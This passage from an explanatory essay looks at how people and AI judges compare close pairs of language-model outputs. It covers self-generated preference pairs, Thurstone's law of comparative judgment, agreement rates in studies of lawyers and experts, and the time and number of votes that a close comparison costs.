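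In the experiment, learning slowed but did not stop. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's outputs with those of an older version of GPT-4. The model won 6% of these comparisons before self-rewarding training, and 11%, 16%, 17% and 20% after the four successive rounds. Wang and colleagues got better results by taking rejected outputs from the initial model and chosen outputs from a more advanced one.

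### How similar self-generated pairs are

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how close the two outputs in a pair were, using pairs from different sources. One set of pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with outputs from many language models. They generated the other set with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the model they wanted to train, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst outputs. For each pair, they computed how similar the two outputs were in meaning and the probability Mistral assigned to each.

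| | Outputs from other models | Mistral's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of chosen and rejected output | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Log probability per token, chosen | −1.140 | −0.268 |
| Log probability per token, rejected | −1.927 | −0.271 |

On average, Mistral gave each token of its own outputs a probability of about 0.76, whether the output was chosen or rejected. It gave tokens in other models' outputs 0.32 when the output was chosen and 0.15 when it was rejected. So the probabilities barely distinguished even the best of Mistral's own outputs from the worst. This is a drawback of on-policy sampling, which replaces pairs from a mixture of models with pairs from one. The table compares two sources at one moment, so it does not show that pairs get closer as a model improves.

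Shen and colleagues say that such similar outputs are hard for a reward model to rank accurately. They also suspect that using DPO to force a model to separate two similar and highly probable outputs can make the gradient too large, which may be why repeated DPO produces longer and less informative outputs. Wang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite. Both could be right about different pairs, since a similarity of 0.86 is some way from identical and the theorem only guarantees a small update when the representations are very close. Measuring the size of the updates in successive rounds would test this more directly.

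For Mistral, the benefit of training on its own outputs apparently outweighed the loss of contrast between them, at least in one round. When the same reward model ranked both sets, training on Mistral's own outputs gave a win rate of 25% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 16% for outputs from other models. Part of this advantage came from longer outputs, which the benchmark tends to favour. Correcting for length narrowed the difference to 24% against 21%.

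### Nearly equal ratings on Arena

On the public website Arena, the leading models now have almost the same rating. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology news site, the top three in early September had 1507, 1505 and 1504 points, and the whole top ten were above 1492. On the Elo scale, a 3-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated model 50.4% of the time, and a 15-point lead raises that to 52%.

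The gap between leading models varies by type of task. A month earlier, IT之家 reported that the first model led the fifth by 13 points on the overall ranking. On a separate ranking for building web pages, the first model led the fourth by 37 points, which corresponds to a 55% preference for the first model. The leaders were close in late summer 2026, but two reports a month apart are not enough to establish whether the gap had been shrinking.

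Two models with close ratings can still produce outputs that differ widely in quality, because a rating reflects how a model does on average over many prompts and samples. If two models have the same average and the same spread $s$, their outputs still differ by 1.13$s$ on average, and each model wins about half the time. One model may be much better at poems and the other at legal questions, and their ratings could still be identical. But when ratings are close, pairing the best model with the next-best model no longer adds much contrast, so most of the gap between their outputs has to come from the prompt and from chance.

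### Harder prompts and longer tasks

If answers to easy prompts can only get so good, harder prompts should widen the quality gap again. Touvron and colleagues had judges write fairly simple prompts for the first model and progressively more complex ones for later models, though their aim was to teach the model new skills. To check whether the prompts had become harder, they generated outputs to prompts from each batch and scored them with a reward model. Both the best and the median scores fell from batch to batch, which suggests that the later prompts were harder. But the share of "negligibly better/unsure" labels kept rising, so the harder prompts did not fully offset the improvement in the model. They may have slowed the narrowing of the gap, although testing this would have required a second group of judges who kept writing simple prompts.

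Automated tests show more clearly that harder questions can reveal differences between models. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index of model capabilities, partly by replacing questions that models had largely mastered with harder ones. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. The index counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, although its developer had not yet released the parameters. The top three models overall stayed close, at 58, 57 and 55. The revision also changed which skills the index covers, so the wider lead is not purely an effect of difficulty. The index also compares models' average scores, while a judge compares single outputs. Still, in both cases two systems can look alike because the questions are too easy to separate them.

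Prompts can also be too hard. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, only one pair in 50 contains a success and a failure, just as when it succeeds 99% of the time. A developer who wants wide gaps therefore needs prompts on which the current model succeeds about half the time, and has to replace them as the model improves.

Long tasks are a likely source of such prompts. An AI agent that edits software or runs an experiment may take hundreds of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. Suppose each step has the same chance of success, independent of the others, and the agent can't recover from a mistake. The table shows the share of pairs of attempts in which exactly one succeeds.

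| Steps in the task | Agent with 99% success per step | Agent with 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | 46% | 17% |
| 700 | 0.2% | 50% |

The stronger agent's outcomes are more alike than the weaker agent's on the tasks of 10 and 100 steps, but they differ much more on the task of 700 steps, which the weaker agent almost never completes. The numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and repair mistakes. But they show why the gap shrinks when a model improves and its tasks stay the same, and why it can widen again when people give the model longer or harder work.

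However, a wider gap is not always easier for the judge to see. One of the tests Artificial Analysis added measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept an agent's code change. If two changes both look tidy but only one works, a judge who reads them without running them may call the pair a tie.

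## How small a difference people can detect

Psychologists first measured how well people can tell apart physical quantities such as weights and shades of grey. In 1927, Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* extended the method to qualities that can't be measured physically, such as how good a handwriting sample or an English composition is. A person who compares the same two handwriting samples twice may choose differently the second time. Thurstone inferred that the impression a sample makes varies from one occasion to the next, so when two samples are close in quality, the worse one sometimes makes the better impression.

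### From noisy impressions to choices

Suppose a judge compares two outputs with quality levels $q_1$ and $q_2$. The judge's impression of each output is its quality plus a random error. The errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, which is the judge's noise. The judge chooses the output with the higher impression.

1. The judge chooses the first output when $q_1+e_1 > q_2+e_2$. This happens when $e_2-e_1$ is smaller than the gap $g = q_1-q_2$.
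2. The variances of independent errors add up, so $e_2-e_1$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$.
3. The probability of choosing the first output is therefore

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its average. Choices depend only on the ratio of the gap to the noise, so halving the gap has the same effect as doubling the noise.

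In Thurstone's general law, the two outputs can have different noise and their errors can be correlated, so $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ becomes $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the errors.

The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same argument if the errors have a slightly lopsided Gumbel distribution instead of a bell curve. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) treats Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model as special cases of one family. The choice between them rarely matters because the fitted models are usually very similar, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. If we scale them to agree at 75%, Thurstone's model predicts 91% where Bradley-Terry predicts 90%. On this scale, the Bradley-Terry score difference $d$ is about $1.15\,g/\sigma$. Because $d$ measures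 the quality gap in units of the judges' noise, careless judges produce small score differences.

### Thresholds, lapses and two judges

The psychometric function relates the size of a difference to the share of correct choices. With two options, it starts at 50%, because people can only guess when there is no difference, and rises as the difference grows. The just noticeable difference is the gap at which 75% of choices are correct, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. Under the equal-noise law, it is $0.95\,\sigma$. The name is a little misleading, because accuracy doesn't change abruptly there. Even at a tenth of that difference, people choose correctly about 53% of the time.

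The just noticeable difference in a physical quantity often grows with the quantity, and Weber's law states that it grows in proportion. In the exact form given in Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws*, the ratio between two magnitudes that people can tell apart at a given success rate is constant. If someone can tell 102 grams from 100 grams 75% of the time, the law predicts that they will need 204 grams to do as well against 200.

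People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the size of the difference, for example because they blink or press the wrong key. The lapse rate $\lambda$ is the share of wrong answers that would remain however large the difference became. With lapses, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) = \lambda + (1-2\lambda)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

and accuracy never exceeds $1-\lambda$. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time corresponds to a lapse rate of 5%, since half of the random answers are right by luck. Errors on the easiest pairs in a study are not necessarily lapses. As *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out, they can also come from low sensitivity, in which case an even easier pair would remove them.

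Suppose two judges compare outputs on the arbitrary point scale used earlier. The careful judge has a noise of 5 points and the careless judge has a noise of 10. The last column shows the results when 10% of pairs also get random answers.

| Quality gap | Careful judge | Careless judge | Careless judge who also guesses on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 76% | 64% | 62% |
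| 10 | 92% | 76% | 73% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 92% | 88% |
| 40 | 100% | 99.8% | 95% |

The careful judge can just notice a gap of 5 points, but the careless one needs a gap of almost 10. The careless judge's extra noise lowers accuracy most at moderate gaps, while guessing lowers it most when the answer is obvious. A developer who screens judges with obvious pairs will therefore catch the guessers but learn little about who can judge close pairs.

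The same model shows what a narrower spread of quality does to a judge. If the quality levels of a model's outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the judge sees random pairs and never lapses, the share of correct choices is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

When $s$ falls from 15 points to 5, as it does between two of the hypothetical models in the previous section, the careful judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% and the careless judge's from 81% to 65%, even though neither has become worse at judging.

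Ignoring lapses can distort estimates of a judge's sensitivity. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, describe an observer who completes six blocks of about 50 trials but blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve has no lapse term, that one error cuts its slope from 1.05 to 0.56. With a lapse term, the slope hardly changes. The standard losses for reward models and DPO have no lapse term either, so careless labels on obvious pairs may cause these methods to underestimate the gaps between outputs.

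### What carries over to text

Weber's law needs a physical measure such as grams, and no such measure exists for the quality of an essay. Thurstone's law works without one because it builds a scale from the judges' choices, with the noise in their judgments as the unit. But the law cannot identify a correct choice, so if every judge overrates long outputs, the scale will place long outputs higher.

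Educators had already tried such a scale on prose. Edward Thorndike, in *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale* (1913), reports that 160 members of the English section of a 1912 teachers' conference ranked short passages by school pupils, a college freshman and famous authors. The scale's unit was a difference in quality that 75 of 100 judges would get right. The teachers rated a passage by Thackeray about equal to two by high-school pupils, and 70% of them preferred the freshman's passage to Thackeray's.

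The teachers had only forty minutes for all their judgements. Thorndike argued that with more care, 80 in 100 judges might notice a difference that 75 had noticed before, and it would then count as 1.25 units instead of 1, although the passages were the same. The data fit this explanation, since earlier, more careful judges had put two of the specimens 3.0 units apart and the hurried teachers put them 2.5 apart. The just noticeable difference for text therefore depends on the judges and the time they have, so there is no single value for prose.

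The assumption of equal noise is also doubtful. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined two handwriting samples of equal average merit, one easy to judge and the other ambiguous, each compared with the same weaker sample. The easy one might win 90 or 95% of the time and the ambiguous one only 70 or 80%, although the average difference in merit is the same. He thought English compositions were unlikely to be equally ambiguous. An AI judge in *Elo-Evolve* (2026) chose correctly in 55.1% of comparisons between outputs one quality level apart, and its accuracy peaked at a gap of two levels. With equal noise, accuracy would keep rising as the gap widened.

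The law puts outputs on a single scale, but they differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else. One scale can still work if judges weigh these dimensions in roughly the same way. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgements if the group was not "split in some curious way" over particular features. Readers with opposite tastes in poetry would be split in that way.

Similarity between outputs can make a judge's task easier, because errors that affect both outputs cancel. Thurstone gave the example of a judge in a generous mood who overrates both samples. He expected the correlation between errors to be near zero for complex things like handwriting, but the correlation could be much higher for two outputs that make the same argument in nearly the same words. If it is 0.9, the just noticeable difference falls from $0.95\,\sigma$ to $0.30\,\sigma$. An editor can easily say which of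 two versions of a sentence is better, even though the gap between them is much smaller than the gaps between whole essays. So when a model's outputs grow more alike, the noise in comparing them may shrink along with the gap. That would reduce the loss of accuracy calculated above, but by an unknown amount.

Comparing texts relies on memory more than comparing lifted weights does. A judge who has just finished a second ten-page memo compares it partly with a recollection of the first, which probably adds noise, especially for longer texts. Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* describes the ideal case for the law of comparative judgment as one observer who judges every pair several hundred times. That is impractical with essays because judges would remember them, so researchers usually pool judgments from many people instead.

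On the other hand, a judge can reread and average the results, though this reduces only the errors that change from one reading to the next. A lawyer who misunderstands a clause will probably misunderstand it again. If each reading's error were independent, averaging four readings would halve the noise, and the careless judge in the table would do as well as the careful one. Real rereading helps less than that, and it takes time.

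### Lawyers comparing graded legal work

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a psychophysical experiment on model outputs. It used 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or analysing a motion to dismiss, and prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on each. The prompt set the quality level on six dimensions at once, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. The study generated 50 outputs for each task and level so that the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad output.

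The researchers deliberately kept the quality levels close so that the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. GPT-5.4, acting as an AI judge, preferred excellent to good outputs in 69 of 100 comparisons, and good to intermediate ones in 67 of 100. Other ways of creating the levels had produced agreement of up to 90%.

Then 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, made 1,530 comparisons. They had to pick one output each time, "even if it feels like a coin toss". They preferred the higher-level output 66.9% of the time. Under Thurstone's law, that rate corresponds to about two thirds of a just noticeable difference.

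Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. If every lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, two lawyers would agree 55.7% of the time. The disagreements therefore look like independent noise around a small gap. Some of that noise comes from the outputs, because two lawyers rarely saw the same ones.

To compare adjacent levels with distant ones, the researchers pooled the votes within each task and checked whether the higher level came out ahead.

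| Levels compared | Tasks on which the pooled votes favoured the higher level |
|---|---|
| Good and intermediate | 28 of 30 |
| Excellent and good | 25 of 30 |
| Excellent and intermediate | 29 of 30 |

These figures are much higher than 66.9% because pooling votes averages out individual errors. If each vote were right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 votes, the average number here, would be right about 93% of the time.

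A subset of 300 comparisons, which 12 of the lawyers later repeated in altered form, shows how the distance between quality levels affects single votes. In the original versions, lawyers preferred excellent to good outputs in 64.2% of 120 comparisons and excellent to intermediate outputs in 74.4% of 180. If the two steps between levels were equal, Thurstone's law would predict 77% for the double step, given 64.2% for the single one. The observed 74.4% is reasonably close to that for samples of this size.

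However, much of the difference the lawyers detected may have been length. The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. For the repeated comparisons, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent output and regenerated its competitor to be longer by about as many words as it had been shorter.

| Comparison | Chose excellent when it was longer | Chose excellent when it was shorter |
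|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The researchers separated the two influences by assuming that being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If $L$ is the contribution of length and $Q$ the contribution of everything else, then

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5+Q+L \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5+Q-L$$

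Adding and subtracting the two equations gives $L$ = 13.3 and $Q$ = 7.0 percentage points. On this estimate, length accounts for about 66% of the excellent outputs' original advantage. If both outputs were equally long, lawyers would choose the excellent one only 57% of the time, which corresponds to about a quarter of a just noticeable difference. The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the share not linked to length, about 34%, runs from 6% to 57%.

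Some of $L$ may reflect quality rather than bias. A longer memo may cover an exception that the shorter one leaves out, and a model told to write more may have produced a better memo as well as a longer one. But the size of the difference in length hardly mattered. In the original data, lawyers preferred the higher level 64.0% of the time when the outputs differed by the fewest words and 65.7% when they differed by the most. If extra words mattered mainly because of their content, a large surplus should help more than a small one.

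The most experienced lawyers agreed least often with the intended order. Those with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher-level output 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. These groups are small (seven and three lawyers), but the result is still a reason not to treat the levels as an answer key. Senior lawyers may have had a different standard, such as a stronger preference for brevity. The levels come from the prompts, and nobody independently measured how good each output was.

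### Do better outputs need larger gaps?

If something like Weber's law held for quality, judges would need a larger gap to tell two excellent outputs apart than two mediocre ones. Comparisons would then get harder as models improved, even if the gaps between outputs stayed the same. This is a conjecture for text, and evidence from other kinds of choice is mostly against it.

If Thurstone's scale uses the just noticeable difference as its unit, that difference has the same size everywhere by definition, so the scale cannot show whether it changes with quality. A test needs a separate measure of quality, such as the number of errors in a proof. Researchers could plant errors in proofs and compare how often judges pick the better one when the proofs contain one and two errors, and when they contain eleven and twelve. Judges might well find the first pair easier, because the difference is proportionally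 larger. In that case Weber's law would apply to flaws, and better outputs would be easier to tell apart.

Something similar happens with scatterplots, which show how closely two quantities are related. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) reports that people detect smaller differences in correlation when the correlation is higher. Perhaps viewers respond to how widely the dots scatter, and notice a small change more easily when there is little scatter.

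The broadest evidence comes from *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy* (Pirrone, Sala and Evans, 2025), a reanalysis of 40 datasets in which people chose between two options, such as snacks, posters, gambles or patches of light. After allowing for the difference in value between the options, it found no consistent effect of their combined value on accuracy. The exception was brightness, where accuracy fell in six of seven datasets as both patches got brighter. Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos*, maintain that people are better at discriminating between high-value options. The 2025 reanalysis included data from their experiments and found this pattern in some datasets but not in general. Choosing a snack is very different from comparing legal memos, but these results make it hard to argue that judgements of value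 generally follow Weber's law.

The lawyers' pooled votes lean slightly the other way. They ranked good outputs above intermediate ones on three more tasks than they ranked excellent outputs above good ones. A difference of three tasks out of 30 could easily be chance, and the step from good to excellent may have been smaller than the step from intermediate to good.

Better outputs could still be harder to compare if they are longer or contain subtler arguments, because judges may form more variable impressions of them. This added noise would raise the just noticeable difference. The cause would be length and subtlety rather than quality itself, so two short, clear, excellent answers should be no harder to tell apart than two short, clear, mediocre ones with the same gap in quality.

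## How often people agree on close pairs

The lawyers who compared graded legal work chose the higher-level output 67% of the time, but two lawyers who judged the same task and levels favoured the same level only 55% of the time. For judges who do better than chance, agreement is always lower than accuracy unless both are perfect. Suppose two judges independently pick the better output of a pair, each with probability $p$. Both are right with probability $p^2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-p)^2$, so

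$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2+(1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}+2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

| Chance that each judge picks the better output | Quality gap, in just noticeable differences | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 50.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 2.4 | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Agreement above chance grows with the square of the judges' accuracy above chance, so it hardly changes while they are close to guessing. With an answer key, about 400 judgements can distinguish a judge who is right 55% of the time from one who guesses at random, at the 95% confidence level. A developer relying on agreement without a key would need about 38,000 pairs, each judged twice.

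High agreement doesn't prove that judges are right, either, because the formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$. If two judges both favor long outputs and therefore pick the better output only 25% of the time, they also agree on 62.5% of pairs.

### What 63% agreement implies

Bai and colleagues compared their crowdworkers' choices with those of Anthropic researchers on about 320 test pairs. Average agreement was about 63%, which they considered poor compared with similar projects. The sample may have been harder than usual, since their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

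If everyone had the same accuracy on every pair, 63% agreement would mean that each person picked the better output about 75% of the time. But the researchers and crowdworkers may have differed in skill. If one judge has accuracy $p$ and the other $q$, they agree with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. With 63% agreement, if the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right about 66% of the time.

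The pairs may also have differed in difficulty. If judges were 95% accurate on a third of the pairs and guessed on the rest, they would agree 63.5% of the time, although their average accuracy would be only 65%. So a single agreement rate can't show whether a dataset contains mostly moderately hard pairs, or a few easy pairs and many on which judges can only guess. Researchers have to sort the pairs by how close they are to find out.

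### Agreement at different gaps

Touvron and colleagues sorted their test pairs by the strength label the judge had chosen. They then measured how often each of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, gave the judge's preferred output the higher score.

| Judge's label | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
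| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

These figures measure how well a model predicts people's choices, not how often people agree with one another, and some of the errors are the model's own. Even when a judge called one output significantly more helpful, the model's prediction differed from the judge's choice almost one time in five. But Touvron and colleagues report that people also agreed with one another more on distinct pairs than on similar ones.

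They saw a related pattern when they compared finished models. Three people judged each comparison on a seven-point scale, and their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which models were compared. It was near the bottom for models with similar win rates, such as the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and near the top when one model was clearly better. Part of this difference may arise because AC2 subtracts less for chance agreement when the same model keeps winning.

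Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReFigBench*, measured the gap between outputs separately from the human choice. They had AI agents rebuild 1,000 figures from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides. GPT-5.4, as the judge, scored each slide out of 100. People then compared pairs of slides without knowing which agent had made them. The table shows how often the judge gave the higher score to the slide a person preferred, leaving out ties.

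| Difference between the AI judge's scores | Agreement, one run of the AI judge | Agreement, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 points | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 points or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The 46.7% comes from 306 human choices, too few to distinguish it from a coin flip. Averaging three runs raised agreement in every row, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from noise in the AI judge. Its scores for the same slide varied by about three points between runs, more than the difference in the first row. The scores also measure more than the gap that people see. A quarter of the points were for how easy the slide was to edit, while people mostly rewarded its appearance.

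Two people agreed with each other 59% of the time, while the AI judge agreed with people 72% of the time. The AI judge could reach a higher rate without any special insight. If two equally reliable people agree 59% of the time, each picks the more popular slide about 71% of the time, so a judge that always picked that slide would match a random person's choice about 71% of the time. The comparison is rough because the 72% excludes ties and the 59% may include them.

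Researchers can also vary the gap by changing which systems they compare. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank AI-written reports on research questions, mostly in computer science. The experts ranked three reports at a time, could declare ties, and spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set. Two experts judged each of the resulting 600 pairs.

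| Systems included | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% |
| Three clearly different systems | 64.1% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| The two best | 55.3% |

Agreement rose as the systems became more distinct. But agreement on the best systems alone was no lower than the overall figure, although we would expect it to be lower if those pairs were the closest. The samples are also small. If all systems appeared equally often, any two were compared about 40 times, which gives the figures for two systems a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The researchers also used the experts' own rankings to decide which systems were distinct, which favours systems on which the experts happened to agree.

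The experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs, whereas two people choosing at random among the three possible answers (either report or a tie) would agree on only 33%. Hwang and colleagues count it as a disagreement when only one expert declares a tie, and they report that half credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. Half credit can't produce that figure, because even giving it for every disagreement would raise agreement to only 77.5%. Full credit would produce it if 28% of pairs were one-sided ties and the experts chose opposite reports on 17%. On that reading, experts often disagreed about whether one report was better but seldom about which one.

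### Are the judges different, or just inconsistent?

The results so far fit the idea that people's choices get noisier as the gap shrinks. But people who each choose consistently might also disagree because they want different things. Hwang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in their study to such differences. One expert's rankings followed that expert's own ratings of how relevant and complete the reports were, while another expert gave more weight to whether the cited sources supported the claims. These patterns are based on about 30 pairs per expert.

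In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested how much the choice of judges matters, using a public dataset of 10,461 pairs from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts had judged each pair. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

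Some disagreement between the groups would occur even if all four people were interchangeable. Suppose each of them independently picks the more popular output with probability $p$ and nobody declares a tie. Among pairs on which each group is unanimous, the groups then choose opposite winners with probability

$$\frac{2p^2(1-p)^2}{\left(p^2+(1-p)^2\right)^2}$$

For $p = 0.82$ this is about 9%. Chance alone could therefore produce the observed reversals, so they don't show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 points more often than with the experts. This is better evidence of a real difference, because the AI judges should have agreed about equally often with both groups if the groups were interchangeable.

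Jha also found that disagreement between the groups did not depend on how unequal the two models were. The groups' labels differed on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models, 50.3% of those in the middle, and 51.4% of those from the most unequal models. If small gaps cause disagreement, these figures should have fallen. This is the most direct evidence for the rival explanation, but it has two weaknesses:

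- The gap between two models' averages says little about the gap between two particular outputs. The six models' win rates all lay within about 20 points of one another, so even the most unequal models probably produced many close pairs.
- When the two members of a group disagreed, a fixed rule decided the group's label. This happened on about half the pairs for the experts alone, and such arbitrary labels could hide a trend.

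Despite this disagreement, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. Most of their differences could cancel out over thousands of pairs, or the models may have been far enough apart in quality that the differences didn't affect the order. When Jha resampled the data, switching between the two groups changed at least one model's rank in 28% of cases. For a ranking of ten models, the estimated chance of such a change was 86%.

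*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) linked disagreement to how close individual outputs were to each other. Thirteen crowdworkers scored outputs one at a time on a seven-point scale, and thirteen others compared the same outputs in pairs, with four people judging each item. The scores and the comparisons conflicted on 59% of 500 pairs. Most of these conflicts involved a tie in one format, and only 14% of all pairs had opposite winners in the two formats.

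When separate scoring and direct comparison favored different outputs, the two outputs' scores differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when both formats favored the same one. People's votes were also more evenly divided on the pairs where the formats disagreed. Noise would produce both results, because random errors can reverse a small gap more easily than a large one. But different people did the scoring and the comparing, so differences in taste could also have contributed, as could the format itself. In one case, the people comparing two outputs liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those scoring the outputs separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

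### What repeated judgements would show

Different people should agree less often as the quality gap between two outputs narrows, whether their choices come from firm tastes or from guesswork. Suppose a judge's choice depends on the gap, a stable personal preference (such as a liking for brevity), and noise that changes from one occasion to the next. A large gap outweighs the preference and the noise, so judges usually agree. When the gap is tiny, two judges agree about half the time.

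People may disagree on a close pair because they are guessing or because they have firm but different preferences. Asking the same people again distinguishes these causes, since only people who are guessing contradict themselves. If guessing is the cause, people should contradict themselves more on close pairs.

Intermediate cases are also possible. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in judgements of a pair that comes from stable leanings, with noise supplying the rest, and suppose that both follow bell curves. On a pair that splits the group evenly, one judge makes the same choice twice with probability

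$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

The table gives these values, along with the corresponding ones for a pair on which 75% of choices favour the same output.

| Share of variation from stable leanings | Same judge twice, group split 50/50 | Same judge twice, group split 75/25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 62.5% |
| Half | 67% | 74% |
| Nine tenths | 86% | 89% |
| All | 100% | 100% |
| *Two different judges, in every case* | *50%* | *62.5%* |

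In a small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Preferred the same answer three days later |
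|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

About a third of the choices changed when the same person compared the same two answers again, so differences between judges can't explain the changes. The weaker preferences were also less stable, as one would expect if small gaps between answers make choices noisier, but with so few pairs the 15-point difference could easily be chance.

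If these pairs would have split a larger group evenly, 68% would mean that stable leanings account for about half the variation. If 75% of people would have favoured the same answer, the share would be about a quarter. Both estimates are rough. The experiment counted a move from a preference to "about the same" as a change, which makes people look less consistent than they would in a forced choice. Remembering their first answers would make them look more consistent. Participants' needs may also have changed in three days, for example if a question was about that week's plans.

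The researchers selected pairs whose answers differed greatly in how they used personal information, so these weren't typical near-ties either. Such differences could make people more consistent, because they give people more to notice, or less consistent, because personal detail can be both useful and intrusive.

Evidence from slightly different tasks also suggests that individuals are inconsistent. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study matched their own verdicts only 60% of the time when the format changed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two outputs were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. Carelessness was probably not the main reason for the changed ratings, because they gave the maximum rating in 46 of 48 checks with identical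 outputs.

Inconsistency in each person's own judgements is therefore probably a large part of the disagreement on close pairs, and differences between people add to it. How much each contributes is uncertain, because the 68% agreement between repeated judgements and the 55 to 63% agreement between different judges come from different tasks with different rules for ties. A better test would have several people judge the same pairs twice, with some pairs much closer than others.

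## What a close comparison costs in time and repeated votes

One person's choice on a close pair is unreliable, so a developer who wants to know which output is better must either have that person think for longer or ask more people. The cost of settling one pair is roughly

$$\text{cost} = n \times (t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{decide}}) \times w$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges, $t_{\text{read}}$ is the time each judge spends reading the outputs and checking their claims, $t_{\text{decide}}$ is the time each judge then takes to choose, and $w$ is the hourly pay. Reading time depends mainly on how long and technical the outputs are. The quality gap affects how long judges take to decide and, much more strongly, how many judges the developer needs.

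### How long one person takes to decide

Psychologists often explain decision times with the drift-diffusion model, which Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call the dominant model of its kind in psychology and neuroscience. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simple version with three steps:

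1. The judge takes in the two options. The model counts this as a separate, fixed amount of time.
2. The judge accumulates evidence, starting from zero. Positive evidence favours output A and negative evidence favours output B. On average the evidence grows at a rate $v$, which is the gap as the judge perceives it, but random noise also pushes it up and down.
3. The judge chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at $a$, or B when it reaches $-a$. A cautious judge has a high barrier.

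If A is the better output and $v$ is positive, the judge's accuracy and mean decision time are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

When $v$ is zero, the mean time is $a^2$. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of $2av$, so a more cautious judge produces a larger score difference from the same two outputs.

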